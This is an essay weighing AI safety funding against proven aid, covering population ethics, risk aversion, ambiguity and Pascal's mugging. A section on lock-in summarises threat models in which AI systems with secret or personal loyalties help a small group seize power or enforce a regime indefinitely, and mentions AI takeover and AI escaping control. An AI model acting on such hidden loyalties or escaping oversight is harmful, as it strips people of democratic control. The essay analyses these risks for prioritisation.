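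Someone who is indifferent to extinction can't use these figures as they stand. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value with gambles against extinction, so that a future is half as good as another if it is as good as a 50% chance of the other and a 50% chance of extinction. That scale doesn't work for someone who thinks an empty future is no loss. Part of the shortfall also comes from having fewer people. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to our solar system, but on the Asymmetry the missing people are not a loss. The remaining shortfall, in how well people live, could be much smaller than 90%. It can still matter more than survival on a wide view, because survival has little value on that view beyond the lives of people alive today.

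A conflict between the two aims shows how far the views can come apart. *Beyond Existential Risk* is a paper that criticises Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) splits the value of any action into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

Here P₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing, and K₀ is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities if we act. The first part is the gain in survival, and the second is the value of the trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is if we survive.

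In the paper's example, a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. The gain from survival is worth 1% and the loss from the worse trajectory 5%, so even someone who holds the total view should refuse, although Bostrom's rule favours the government. The case for refusing is even stronger on a wide view, because the government would save an expected 80 million people alive today, while the loss would be equivalent to 5 trillion of the 100 trillion future lives.

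### How AI could fix the course of the future

Most political changes fade or meet resistance, but AI might make some of them permanent. Writers on the subject call this lock-in. Forethought adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then and much less afterwards.

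A government that dominated the world could preserve its constitution by training an AI to understand and enforce the text, and giving control of the police and army to systems loyal to that AI. It could also store copies of the AI in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. Rulers would not have to die if they could copy their minds or train close imitations. They could design later generations to approve of them, rather than having to suppress dissent. A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it could secure itself for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then 40 more.

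The first step might be a coup. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions, or have loyalties that nobody can detect. A few people might also have sole access to systems that can plan a coup or develop new weapons. Democracies may be less protected than they look, because a government that no longer needs human workers or soldiers has less reason to listen to them.

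MacAskill expects most future beings to be digital, since they can multiply faster than humans and travel more easily between stars. Early decisions about their rights could therefore affect nearly everyone who will ever live. Treating them as property might give them much worse lives than they could have had. Giving them full voting rights would soon hand them most political power, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. To keep owning their systems, AI companies may also train them not to ask for rights.

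The wide and narrow views differ most over which digital minds it is acceptable to create. On a narrow view, a digital mind designed to enjoy its servitude has no complaint as long as its life is good, but on a wide view its creators should have made a different mind with a better life if they could. Both views condemn creating miserable minds, which gives a strong reason to find out whether software can suffer before companies run it on a vast scale.

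### Can anyone steer the future in the right direction?

All of this assumes that people today can have a lasting influence, and Thorstad argues that long-term effects may matter most in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines the related worry that far-future effects are so hard to predict that the expected value of our actions depends mainly on their near-term effects. According to a passage quoted in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, existential catastrophes are an exception because there is a clear way for them to become permanent, while most other attempts to shape the far future are far more speculative. This exception does little for donors who are indifferent to extinction, because extinction is the clearest lasting effect and they don't value preventing it for the sake of the future.

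*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that if sceptics think nothing short of the end of civilisation has lasting effects, they must also accept that preventing an AI takeover has none, because the AI's civilisation would carry on. Forethought adds that past upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot.

The reply about takeover works against people who want to protect the far future from AI but dismiss every other kind of lasting influence. It doesn't work against someone who doubts both. The lock-in story also assumes that developers can make an AI keep its goals for a very long time. If they can't, a dictator couldn't rely on one either, though the risk of AI itself taking control might then be greater. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects this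 century to settle about a third of the present variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. Both estimates are personal judgments.

Knowing which direction is better may be harder than having an effect. MacAskill wants power spread widely, because a dictator would have little need to listen to moral arguments and nobody to bargain with. A commenter on *How to make the future better*, a post summarising this work, was more worried that competition in a decentralised world would derail philosophical progress. If the commenter is right, some of the work against concentrated power does harm. MacAskill concedes that many of the proposals may turn out to be misguided or harmful. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series, calls the central argument "surprisingly robust" but finds too much speculation about how the future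 will go.

A related uncertainty, whether the long-term future is good on balance, matters less to donors who are indifferent to extinction. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may have little or no idea of the answer, and finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Because these donors aren't trying to secure a future for its own sake, they can leave the question open, but they do need to know which of two futures is better.

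People also disagree about what "better" means. Some environmentalists would like most of space to remain a nature reserve forever, while people who value flourishing lives would see that as a huge waste. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which society can find its way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. This means keeping existential risk low, letting many moral outlooks thrive and delaying irreversible decisions. The proposal is more modest than choosing a utopia, but it will not satisfy someone who is already sure that settling space would be a catastrophe. Thomas draws a narrower practical conclusion that is easier to defend, which is that a great many moral views favour reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, whatever they imply about adding good ones.

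### Which AI work gains and which loses

These views favour AI work that affects how well later beings live. MacAskill distinguishes three aims of technical research: value-alignment (the AI wants to do good), corrigibility (it lets people correct it) and control (it couldn't do harm even if it tried). Concern for the quality of the future raises the priority of value-alignment. If people stay in charge, an AI adviser with good character might steer them away from bad decisions. If they lose control, an AI that cared about humans might leave them a flourishing society on Earth, or at least build a good civilisation of its own.

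This is in tension with Gloor's advice to concentrate on AI that accepts correction and to postpone giving it a full set of values. MacAskill wants work on both but admits they can conflict. An AI that reasons about ethics for itself may be harder to correct, and companies will prefer systems whose moral judgments are predictable. On a narrow view, Gloor's advice looks safer, since a nearly right set of values might produce many bad lives, while a merely mediocre future would be no loss.

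Work against coups is much more valuable on wide views. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Donors with these views would also fund research on the rights of digital minds and on who may claim resources in space.

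They might also press for new global institutions to expire unless governments renew them. Forethought offers Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, as a precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and replaced them with definitive ones about nine years later. Slowing AI development would give people more time for such decisions, though on a wide view this benefit has to be weighed against any deaths that earlier medical progress would have prevented.

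Some of these aims conflict. Giving AI systems rights too early could make it easier for them to escape human control. Letting one country build a commanding lead, so that it can slow down without being overtaken, could help it dominate the world.

On strict person-affecting views, projects such as refuges for survivors lose most of their value because their main benefit is that somebody will exist later. Research on preventing an AI from killing everyone and leaving nothing behind also loses most of its value, since it is then compared with malaria nets on how many people alive today it would save. Much technical safety research would prevent an empty future, a bad future and billions of deaths, so a donor who is indifferent to extinction may still fund it to prevent the bad future and the deaths.

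## Does aversion to risk favour AI safety or proven aid?

The comparisons so far have mostly ranked causes by expected value. Donors can accept these estimates and still dislike gambling on AI safety. In the reference case, $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving humanity, while the same amount spent on aid almost certainly saves 200,000 lives. Some donors choose aid for this reason and call themselves risk-averse, while others say risk aversion is why they worry about AI.

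Risk aversion can mean three different attitudes. Outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out. Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. The first is a reason to buy fire insurance, because a fire would be a disaster, while the second is a reason not to, because the premium will probably achieve nothing. The third attitude, ambiguity aversion, is a preference for options whose probabilities are well known.

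### Buchak's weighting

The best-developed theory of outcome risk aversion is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, and p is the probability of the better one. The action's expected value is the value of the worse outcome plus p times the improvement from worse to better. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the function r describes a person's attitude to risk:

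worse + r(p) × (better − worse).

With more outcomes, ranked from the worst (u₁) upwards, each step up adds a term:

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², each uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, so bad outcomes count for more than they do in expected value.

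Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve will certainly offer 49 new species, and another will offer either 100 or none, with equal chances. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 to 49, but with r(p) = p² it is worth only 25. Preferring the certain 49 seems reasonable, and Pettigrew argues that people may be cautious in the same way when they try to do good.

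### One programme, two answers

In the reference case with r(p) = p² and only the 8 billion people now alive counted, a donor who cares about how the world turns out applies r to the probability of the better outcome, survival. The programme raises that probability from 0.9 to 0.9001, which raises its weight from 0.81 to 0.81018. Because the weight rises by 0.00018 and the probability by only 0.0001, the programme is worth 1.8 times its expected value, or about 1.44 million lives. That is about seven times the value of aid, up from four.

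The calculation changes if the donor applies the risk weighting to the difference the programme makes. The worse outcome is then that the money changes nothing, and the better one, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, is that it saves everyone. Squaring that probability gives 1 in 100 million, so the programme is worth 80 lives, compared with 200,000 for aid.

| Value in lives | Expected value | Weighting how the world turns out | Weighting one's own difference |
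|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work, living people only | 800,000 | 1.44 million | 80 |
| The same, with a tenfold smaller effect | 80,000 | 144,000 | 0.8 |
| AI safety work, with 100 trillion future lives | 10 billion | 18 billion | 1 million |
| Proven aid | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

(Aid does slightly worse in the middle column on a strict calculation, because the people it saves would die anyway if humanity went extinct. It is then worth 162,000 lives.)

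Even with outcome risk aversion, aid stays ahead if safety work is ten times less effective than stipulated and only living people count. The factor of 1.8 also depends on survival being likely. With r(p) = p², the factor is about twice the probability of survival, so someone who thinks humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving would multiply the programme's value by about 0.2. This is because Buchak's rule gives less weight to outcomes that are good but unlikely, as survival is on this view.

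Under difference-making risk aversion, aid beats AI safety by 2,500 to 1 if only living people count, but AI safety is still five times better than aid if future lives are included. A rather more cautious donor, with the risk function r(p) = p³, would value the AI safety programme at only 100 lives even with future lives included.

### Does caring about one's own difference make sense?

*On the desire to make a difference*, by Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), is the most sustained criticism of difference-making risk aversion. They argue that benevolence is a preference for the world to go better, which can conflict with a preference that one's own action should matter. In their example, Jon helps after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe so that he can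 save more people, which is hardly a benevolent wish.

Jon cannot control the landslide, so the wish does no harm. When outcomes are risky, though, such a wish can affect what people choose. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with 10 units of goodness after heads and none after tails. Option A adds 10 units either way, so the world ends up with 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing after heads and slightly more than 20 units after tails, so the world ends up with 10 or slightly more than 20. B is better because it gives the same even chance of 10 and a higher total otherwise. But a donor who is averse to difference-making risk compares a certain gain of 10 with an even chance of gaining nothing or slightly more than 20, and can choose A. With r(p) = p², the donor would prefer A until B's gain after tails reached 40.

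B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Outcome risk aversion always favours a stochastically dominant option, but difference-making risk aversion may not. Like AI safety work, B does good only where things would otherwise go badly.

Greaves and colleagues also show that a group of risk-averse donors can make choices that are certain to do less good than others open to them. Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe one saves two lives but does a small harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed. Each prefers the safe project because the risky one has an even chance of achieving nothing. With a risk weighting of r(p) = p², each would accept harm worth up to one life to avoid that chance. If the harm were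 worth 0.9 of a life, their two safe projects would together do the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives, while two risky projects would certainly have saved four.

Donors could avoid this problem by applying their risk weighting to the difference they make together. In the reference case, a thousand programmes that together removed the whole 10% risk would be worth 80 million lives to a group that decided jointly, but only 80,000 in total if members valued their own programmes separately. The result therefore depends on who counts as part of the group. Greaves and colleagues suspect that donors who ask why the group should stop at two people will end up caring about the world as a whole.

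People who care only about the world can also fail collectively, for example when two friends who want to have lunch together go to different restaurants. Greaves and colleagues reply that the friends fail because of mistaken beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo fail because of what they want. But they concede a harder case, in which two people rank every outcome identically and differ only in how averse they are to bad ones. Each makes the choice that looks best to them, and together they are certain to save fewer lives than they could have. So the argument from collective failure, unlike the coin case, also creates some trouble for outcome risk aversion, at least when people have it to different degrees.

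### What can be said for it

Many people feel drawn to saving ten people with 99% certainty over a 1% chance of saving 1,200, although the gamble saves more lives in expectation (12 against 9.9). Someone who gives to a malaria charity can look back on having done something significant, while someone whose donation to AI safety changes nothing has, in one sense, made a sacrifice for no result. Greaves and colleagues think much of this preference comes from a wish for a meaningful life. They reply that if a donor finds meaning in being benevolent, real benevolence should provide more of it than a substitute.

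This answer works against donors who say they only want to do the most good. Others may have different reasons, and Greaves and colleagues allow that compassion or justice might favour global health. Responsibility might also matter. In a well-known thought experiment by Bernard Williams, Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Many philosophers think Jim has a strong reason not to shoot, even if he should do it. Greaves and colleagues think such a reason has less force in philanthropy, because donors usually mean their giving to express benevolence. But responsibility seems more relevant when a donation might do harm than when it might only fail. Many people believe that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. If they are right, a funder whose project might speed up dangerous AI has a reason for special care that is unrelated to a sense of personal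 achievement.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that people may be risk-averse in choices that affect only themselves, but argues that those who choose for others should maximise expected welfare. Other writers try to repair risk aversion. One proposal, in *Better difference-making views*, is to compare the possible results of two actions without regard to which result occurs in which state of the world, which is meant to avoid mistakes like the one in the coin case. Some of the repaired views could favour risky bets such as longtermist projects even more than maximising expected value would. Ignoring very small chances altogether can also favour aid, but that is a separate rule with its own problems.

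### When nobody knows the probabilities

No one could know that $1 billion cuts the risk by exactly 1 in 10,000. In the classic illustration of ambiguity aversion, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. One common model of this attitude averages the lowest and highest expected values that seem possible, giving more weight to the lowest. If the chance of winning with the unknown urn lies between 40% and 60%, and the lowest figure gets three-quarters of the weight, the bet is worth the same as one with a known 45% chance of winning.

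Suppose the safety programme might do anything from cutting the risk by 3 in 10,000 to raising it by 1 in 10,000, a range whose midpoint is the stipulated cut of 1 in 10,000. Counting only living people, the programme would save 2.4 million lives at best and lose 800,000 at worst. A donor who puts three-quarters of the weight on the worst figure would value it at zero. If the range instead ran from no effect to a cut of 2 in 10,000, the same donor would value the programme at 400,000 lives, twice as much as aid. The possibility of doing harm therefore matters more than the width of the range.

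As with risk, it matters whether the donor dislikes ambiguity about what the money achieves or about the state of the world. The danger from AI is already highly uncertain, and Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to think that working on it makes the future more ambiguous. If the risk of extinction might be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and the programme removes a thousandth of it whatever its size, then giving the same three-quarters weight to the higher figure raises the programme's value from 800,000 lives to 1 million. Aid is also less well understood than it looks, because its effects on the distant future are as hard to predict as those of other programmes.

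When people avoid ambiguity about their own individual effect, they can be certain to do worse as a group. Two people can each bet on an urn, one on black and the other on red, where a win saves ten lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they face no ambiguity. Each alone may still prefer the known urn, and then they save fewer people.

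In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a talk about research at Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck describes becoming more averse to ambiguity and less sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion during the work. Much of the value of reducing existential risk comes from a tiny chance of making a difference, and nobody knows whether that chance is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion. Aversion to ambiguity is also a reason to fund research that would narrow this range before funding large projects.

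### Which causes hold up

Laura Duffy applies all three attitudes to a set of causes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). Duffy estimates how much good a $1,000 donation does through malaria nets, a road-safety campaign, cage-free campaigns for hens, two projects for farmed shrimp, and several imaginary projects against existential risk. Some of the imaginary projects are "risky", with a higher expected value but a greater chance of failing or doing harm, and others are "conservative". Duffy also varies how long their effects last, from 100–1,000 years to 10,000–100,000 years.

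To model outcome risk aversion, Duffy applies Buchak's rule to eight possible states of the world, which differ in whether hens suffer immensely, whether shrimp do, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. For difference-making risk aversion, Duffy applies the rule to the effect of the donation, and checks the results with a second theory in which bad results gain weight in proportion to how bad they are. Both methods count a project to reduce existential risk as making a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Another model counts any reduction in risk as a difference, and gives extra weight to the lowest estimates of that reduction.

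The scores below are powers of ten, so a 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000. A negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Cause | Expected value | Worst outcomes | Worst outcomes, plus ambiguity | One's own difference | Ambiguity about the cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: risky, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
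| Existential risk: conservative, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Existential risk: risky, shorter-lived | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Existential risk: conservative, shorter-lived | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cage-free campaigns do best under risk aversion because they are likely to succeed and affect a very large number of animals. They beat malaria nets at least tenfold under almost every setting, and do harm only at the most extreme setting of one model. This result depends on how much hens matter. Duffy assumes that hens, if they are conscious, have on average 0.29 of a human's capacity for welfare. If the figure is only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns probably still beat malaria nets, but by less than tenfold.

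Aversion to bad outcomes or to ambiguity doesn't rule out the conservative projects against existential risk, but aversion to making no difference does. Duffy measures this last aversion by asking how likely a gamble to save 1,000 people would have to be to succeed before someone preferred it to saving ten for certain. The two options have equal expected value at 1%. Anyone who needs at least 3% should fund none of the existential-risk projects in the study. On the same scale, r(p) = p² corresponds to 10%, which makes it a severe test. If r is a power of p, AI safety work and aid in the reference case are equally good for someone who requires about 1.8% and counts only living people, or about 12% and counts future lives as well.

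These thresholds favour AI more than Duffy's do because the reference programme is assumed to do no harm. A chance of achieving nothing can only lower a project's value towards zero, so the negative scores must come from the chance of making things worse. With r(p) = p² and only living people counted, the reference programme becomes worse than nothing if it has more than a 1 in 200 million chance of causing extinction itself, and no real project could rule out a risk that small.

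The study covers small donations at a single moment, many of its inputs are guesses, and its existential-risk projects are not specifically about AI. In Clatterbuck's speculative ranking of AI work, governance and testing AI systems look fairly safe under all three kinds of aversion. A pause in AI development looks riskier because less careful developers might get ahead, and designing new abilities for AI agents looks worst.

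Aversion to risk also affects how projects within a cause compare. The road-safety campaign in Duffy's study has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as malaria nets, yet mild difference-making risk aversion cuts its value by at least half. In animal welfare, Rethink Priorities' overview of this research, *Causes and uncertainty*, reports that one kind of risk aversion favours helping insects, which may not be conscious, and the other two count against it. The choice of attitude to risk can now affect where donations go, since Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund in 2026 that divides them among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

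### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Outcome risk aversion strengthened the case for AI safety work in the reference case because extinction was the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew adds a worse one, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. The model measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
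| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

An imaginary charity cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three futures become proportionally more likely. Judged by expected value, the charity is an excellent use of money. Its work is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

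Pettigrew then applies Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.5, a moderate risk aversion that values an even chance of 100 units at about 35. The long happy future now gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million. The miserable one gets 15 in 100 million, five times as much, although it is a hundred times less likely. By this rule, making survival more likely does more harm than good, and a charity working for a painless end to humanity would come out ahead. Pettigrew finds that this holds for any initial probability of extinction.

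The result also depends on how valuable and how likely the happy future is. If art, science and similar achievements made that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the same level of caution would favour survival again. Pettigrew also thinks a long happy future is very unlikely, and Buchak's rule reduces the weight of good outcomes most when they are improbable. If the happy future remains 100 times as likely as the miserable one but has a chance of more than about 1 in 10,000, the same rule favours preventing extinction. With the harsher r(p) = p², the happy future needs a chance of more than about 1%. Someone who gives a good long future a 5% chance can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

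Pettigrew also argues that even people who are comfortable with risk should choose cautiously for others. In one example, a mountain guide must decide whether eight roped climbers go on or descend. Five would accept the danger and three would not, and the guide cannot ask them. Descending seems right, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious of the people a choice could harm. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. Pettigrew nevertheless says readers should not redirect their giving because of these arguments, and is undecided whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

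In their reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) suggest that the guide should descend for the simpler reason that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. They also doubt that anyone can defer to the attitudes of future people, since our choices affect what those attitudes will be. Suppose a child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born ten years later would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours not waiting, so either choice goes against the attitude of the child it produces.

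They have a further worry about Buchak's rule itself. Imagine two inhabited planets, each with a 70% chance of becoming a utopia and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia. A sufficiently risk-averse humanity would rather end both civilisations than take the gamble. It could die out now and leave the other planet's future to chance, or wait for technology that would have a 50% chance of letting it end civilisation there as well. Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia there from 30% to 15%. Yet if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, with r(p) = p² waiting scores −15.5, against −2 for dying out now. This is because waiting also halves the chance of a utopia, and the rule takes more weight away from the good outcome than from the bad one. People who focus on suffering would wait, so their view and extreme risk aversion can recommend different choices.

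The most practical objection is that people can try to avoid a terrible future without choosing between survival and extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of long misery by making good futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Like Gloor, they also think that attempts to cause extinction could leave survivors in a worse world. Clatterbuck warns against treating extinction as the worst case and says that AI dictatorship and the mistreatment of digital minds may be worse. A donor with strong outcome risk aversion therefore has reason to prioritise work on those dangers over work that only makes survival more likely.

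## Is one donor's chance of averting an AI catastrophe too small to count?

Few donors have $1 billion to spend. If the effect of AI safety work is proportional to the money behind it, a $10,000 donation in the reference case has a 1 in 1 billion chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. The same $10,000 would save two lives through aid. The AI safety donation still saves more lives in expectation, eight if only people alive today count and 100,000 if the 100 trillion future lives count as well. But many people think they should ignore a 1 in 1 billion chance, whatever is at stake. This view goes further than the dislike of achieving nothing, which reduces the weight given to small chances but never to zero.

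### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for a little money and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying. But if he gives the promise even a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, paying is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can make up for it by promising more days.

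Pascal could say that the chance is exactly zero. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that, on the standard theory of evidence, a probability that starts at zero must stay there, so Pascal would have to go on disbelieving even after visiting the Seventh Dimension several times.

Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept fanaticism. This means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain modest one, whenever the enormous good is large enough. Some arguments for reducing existential risk sound fanatical. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites a passage in which Bostrom assumes only a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth far more than saving a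 billion people.

### The chance of making the difference

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that whether a donation resembles the mugging depends on the probability that it makes a difference, and that a high risk of catastrophe is little evidence about that probability. The paper responds to people who work on AI safety, who often say that their case is nothing like the mugging because the risk from AI is around 10%. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all people to heaven or all to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, yet you would be foolish to pay, because the chance that your wallet changes the result is minute.

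The high risk answers this objection better for governments than for individuals, since a government that took a 10% danger seriously could plausibly reduce it a good deal. For individuals, who need a further argument, Thornley adds that the outcome is still open and that almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will shape it. This is weak evidence that one person can make a difference, because nearly everyone is that close to powerful people and hardly anyone influences them.

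Thornley's conclusion is easier to defend for people who work in the field. Dividing Hazem's illustrative figures for the whole field by the number of people in it gives the average worker a share of about 1 in 37,000 on the high figure and 1 in 3.7 million on the low one. These are guesses, but they are of the same order as chances that people routinely act on. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives several examples, which the table compares with the donation.

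| Event | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Serious injury from crossing a British road once without looking | 8 in 1 million |
| Fatal crash caused by engine failure, per airline flight | less than 1 in 1 million |
| Casting the deciding vote among 10 million voters | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| A planet-killing asteroid hitting Earth in a given century | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
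| $10,000 averting an AI catastrophe in the reference case | 1 in 1 billion |

Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never have, and any one pilot could probably skip the training without harm. Nobody thinks these pilots are victims of Pascal's mugging. The post therefore suggests a probability of 1 in 1 million as a cautious threshold above which the charge should not apply, and calls 1 in 10 billion "reasonably pascalian". *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) makes a similar point about seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors, and argues that it is hard to dismiss the usual longtermist projects without dismissing these too.

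The seat belt comparison has limits. A $10,000 donation's chance of mattering is a thousand times smaller than the 1 in 1 million threshold. Buckling a seat belt also takes almost no effort, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that the example cannot justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

Some of the disagreement is about the evidence for the probability more than its size. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* would act on even a 1 in 1 trillion chance of averting extinction if good astronomical data supported it, but would distrust a probability that was more or less made up. The figure for AI donations is closer to a made-up probability than to one based on good data. The post's author agreed that weak evidence is a reason to lower an estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, but thought people should then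 take the lowered estimate at face value.

Another commenter proposed checking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. For all Pascal knows, an unseen rival of the mugger will reward him for refusing to pay. For AI, the question is whether safety work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. If a donor can't tell, ignoring probabilities below some threshold won't resolve that uncertainty.

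### Where to draw the line

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the early eighteenth century, and Kosonen records three thresholds that its defenders have chosen:

- Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore it.
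- Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37, which keeps nobody awake at night.
- Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that always maximising expected value will sometimes make people almost certain to end up needlessly poor and close to death. He thinks each person may choose, within reason, a threshold below which to ignore small probabilities. The donor's 1 in 1 billion chance is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but about two million times higher than Monton's.

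But the effect of a threshold depends on what it applies to. Kosonen considers three ways discounting small probabilities might defeat longtermism and argues that none succeeds.

An AI catastrophe is likely enough to count under the simplest discounting rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting. This rule ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold and maximises expected value over the rest. The probability of catastrophe is 10% in the reference case, and even Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low 0.1%, which Kosonen uses, is above Buffon's threshold.

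The simplest rule is seriously flawed because its verdict depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we spread a 10% risk of extinction evenly over the hours of a century, the probability of extinction in any given hour is about 1 in 9 million. A threshold of 1 in 1 million would then exclude every hour, and so the whole 10% risk. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories which ignore improbable states of the world cannot avoid this kind of dependence.

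A rule called tail discounting avoids the flaw. It ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, such as the worst and best 1 in 10,000. Dividing an outcome into hours doesn't move it to either end of the ranking. A 10% chance of extinction is much too large to fit in the ignored part, so the donation keeps almost exactly the same value.

AI safety may still beat malaria nets even if we ignore the future's unlikely best cases, such as the settlement of space. Kosonen assumes that $10,000 would either cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion or save 2.5 lives through malaria nets. AI safety is then ahead if more than 25 billion people will live after the next hundred years. At a steady population of 11 billion, humanity would need an expected lifespan of only 265 years, which is possible even if the risk of extinction is as high as 1 in 6 per century.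 For work on asteroids to beat nets, the expected lifespan would have to be about 600 million years. In the reference case, the donation to AI safety is ten times more effective than Kosonen assumes, and it beats aid even if nobody is born after today.

### When the donor's own effect is too small

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen calls the remaining argument the strongest. It ignores improbable states of the world, as opposed to improbable outcomes. For a donor with $10,000 there are three states:

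| State of the world | Probability | If the money goes to AI safety | If the money goes to aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone whatever the donor does | about 10% | Extinction | Extinction, after two lives are saved |
| The donation is decisive | 1 in 1 billion | Survival | Extinction, after two lives are saved |
| Humanity survives whatever the donor does | about 90% | Survival | Survival, and two lives are saved |

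Any threshold above 1 in 1 billion removes the middle row. Aid is better in both remaining rows, so the donor should choose aid.

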